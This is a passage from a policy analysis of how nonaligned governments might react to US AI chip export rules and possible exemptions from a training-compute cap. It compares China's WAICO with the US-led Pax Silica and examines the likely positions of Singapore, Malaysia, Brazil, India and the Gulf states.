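China and the United States have each set up an international AI group, and neither has won over all the nonaligned states. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that would uphold the UN Charter and promote cooperation on AI governance. These stated aims are very general and include neither a limit on training nor a promise to avoid American chips.

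Supercar Blondie, an entertainment site, published a complete membership list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The list matches the regional totals that Reuters gave in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Besides China and Russia, the members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Pakistan. India, Singapore, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not on the list, and Oman is the only Gulf monarchy that signed.

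The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. By June 2026 it included India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said then that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity and not through restrictions, so a training cap would be a considerable change of tone.

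On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It apparently prompted Mao Ning's remark the next day about "exclusive groupings". The signatories, who included India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, agreed to set up working groups and reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. Signing did not guarantee any of them a supply of chips, as Singapore learned a day later.

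Membership is a poor guide to whose side a state would take. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. BIS does not appear to have been punishing states for joining the Chinese organisation when it named five countries in November. Three of them had joined, but Singapore and Thailand had not and received the same treatment. South Africa had joined, and BIS did not name it.

### What they have asked for in international forums

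Most of these governments have been willing to support both powers' proposals at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on building AI capacity in developing countries that July, both without a vote. They have been less willing to follow Washington when it opposes a UN role. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

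The Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, used stronger language in its 2023 Havana Declaration. It rejected technological monopolies and said that states that dominate information technology should not use that position to contain other countries' legitimate development. At their July 2025 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and defended each country's right to benefit from the technology and write its own rules.

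China could quote both texts against American chip controls, but it would struggle to turn either group against a Gulf exemption. The UAE belongs to both groups, which normally adopt their texts by consensus, so it could block criticism of its own campus. An exemption for Israel would be easier to attack because Israel belongs to neither group, and Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with it. France is not a member either, but it would probably attract less hostility. China might therefore find the most support for objecting to Israel's exemption, even though Israel is the partner with the least compute to exempt.

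Governments at India's AI summit in February 2026 also focused on spreading access to AI. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. India joined Pax Silica the same week.

Supporters of these texts want more computing power for developing countries, so they might resent the cap itself more than an exemption from it. Many would not be affected by either for some time. A country with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of full speed. Malaysia is different because it rents out data centres on a large scale. The largest customers would have a reason to choose Abu Dhabi over Johor, Malaysia's main data centre region, if only Abu Dhabi could host training runs above the cap.

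### Resentment, a bid for the same terms, or indifference

Nonaligned governments might resent an exemption as proof that Washington reserves better terms for its allies. If so, they would probably criticize what others receive. They might instead see it as a deal they could get too, in which case they would probably offer something in return for better terms. Or they might not care, as long as their own chips arrived, and would accept the rules and ask about deliveries.

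| State | Group | Response to the November rule | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pax Silica | Offered checks and sought "trusted access" | Bid for better terms |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Promised customer checks and sought continued access | Bid for better terms |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Promised to comply and asked for a list of buyers | Indifference so long as chips arrive |
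| Thailand | Neither | Promised action on re-exports and sought talks on supply | Either a bid or indifference |
| Brazil | WAICO | Set up a task force and may contest the rule | Unclear |
| India | Pax Silica | Not among the five | Bid, judging by its earlier deals |

No government in the table clearly fits the resentment reading, though Brazil could move towards it if Washington refused many licences. South Africa has joined WAICO, but that alone isn't enough to assign it to any of the three readings.

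India shows how a government's reading of exemptions can change. In 1998 it denounced the nuclear order as apartheid, but in 2008 it accepted a special waiver from that order's rules. In 2018 Washington also put India in Country Group A:5, the favoured export group that the UAE joined in 2026. A government that expects to receive an exemption later has little reason to attack exemptions in principle.

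But Washington might ask for a lot in return. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the UAE's G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks in which it sold its Chinese investments, removed Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Exame reported that BIS had included Brazil partly because Huawei runs cloud services there. If Brazil asked for the UAE's terms, Washington might well ask it to give up Huawei. A series of such bargains could be worse for China than the original exemption, because each would move another country's data centres away from Chinese suppliers. Beijing therefore has reason to offer these states more than agreement that Washington is unfair.

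### What the Gulf states would want

The UAE would want to keep its exemption without becoming the reason an agreement collapsed. It needs American chips, but it also sells oil to China. When it joined Pax Silica in January 2026, the areas of cooperation under discussion included computing, advanced manufacturing, logistics and mineral processing, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. The UAE hopes to be a hub for all of these, and it would lose business if the United States and China forced their partners to choose between them.

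Abu Dhabi might therefore try to satisfy Beijing directly, for instance by admitting Chinese inspectors to the campus or reserving some of its capacity for Chinese customers. Reserving capacity would be difficult, because the November rule requires a licence for all but a tiny share of such a campus.

The UAE would have less reason to help other countries get the same terms, because part of an exemption's value comes from its rarity. If Malaysia and Brazil could also host runs above the cap, Abu Dhabi would have to compete with them on price. The UAE could support equal access in a BRICS declaration while privately hoping that Washington kept the list of exempt countries short. Other Gulf governments might side with the excluded states. Oman has joined China's organisation, and Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences for its chips, has reason to resent its neighbour's better treatment.

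### Why agreement with China's complaint might not become support

These governments could agree that Washington was unfair and still want China to keep to the limits. If a cap reduced the risk of a serious AI accident or attack, a Chinese defection would raise that risk for Indonesia and Brazil too, though they had no part in the dispute. A renewed race would probably also make it harder for them to buy chips. Washington would worry more about diversion to China and might tighten its export licensing, while Chinese factories would have fewer chips to export.

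The AUKUS dispute is a useful precedent. Indonesia and Malaysia publicly expressed concern about Australia's nuclear-powered submarines in 2021, so they shared part of China's complaint. China still could not gather enough support for its critical resolution at the IAEA in 2022. That year, Indonesia separately proposed closer monitoring of nuclear fuel in submarines generally. In a dispute over AI exemptions, Indonesia could likewise call for one rule for every large data centre, which would put pressure on the United States without excusing a Chinese breach of the agreement.

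China's use of economic pressure would also weaken its appeal. Its rare earth controls of April 2025 left Indian carmakers short of magnets. In July Modi told the BRICS summit that no country should use critical minerals as a weapon. If Beijing slowed mineral exports in response to a Gulf exemption, it might harm some of the governments whose sympathy it wanted.

Some nonaligned states could gain from a Chinese defection, however. Malaysian data centres might find many new customers if Chinese laboratories no longer had to obey a cap, at least until Washington cut off the data centres' supply of chips. A government in that position might call for both powers to return to the agreement while its data centres kept serving both. That would not amount to support for Beijing, but Beijing might not need support as long as Malaysia kept selling computing power, declined to join penalties and responded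 slowly to inspectors' requests.
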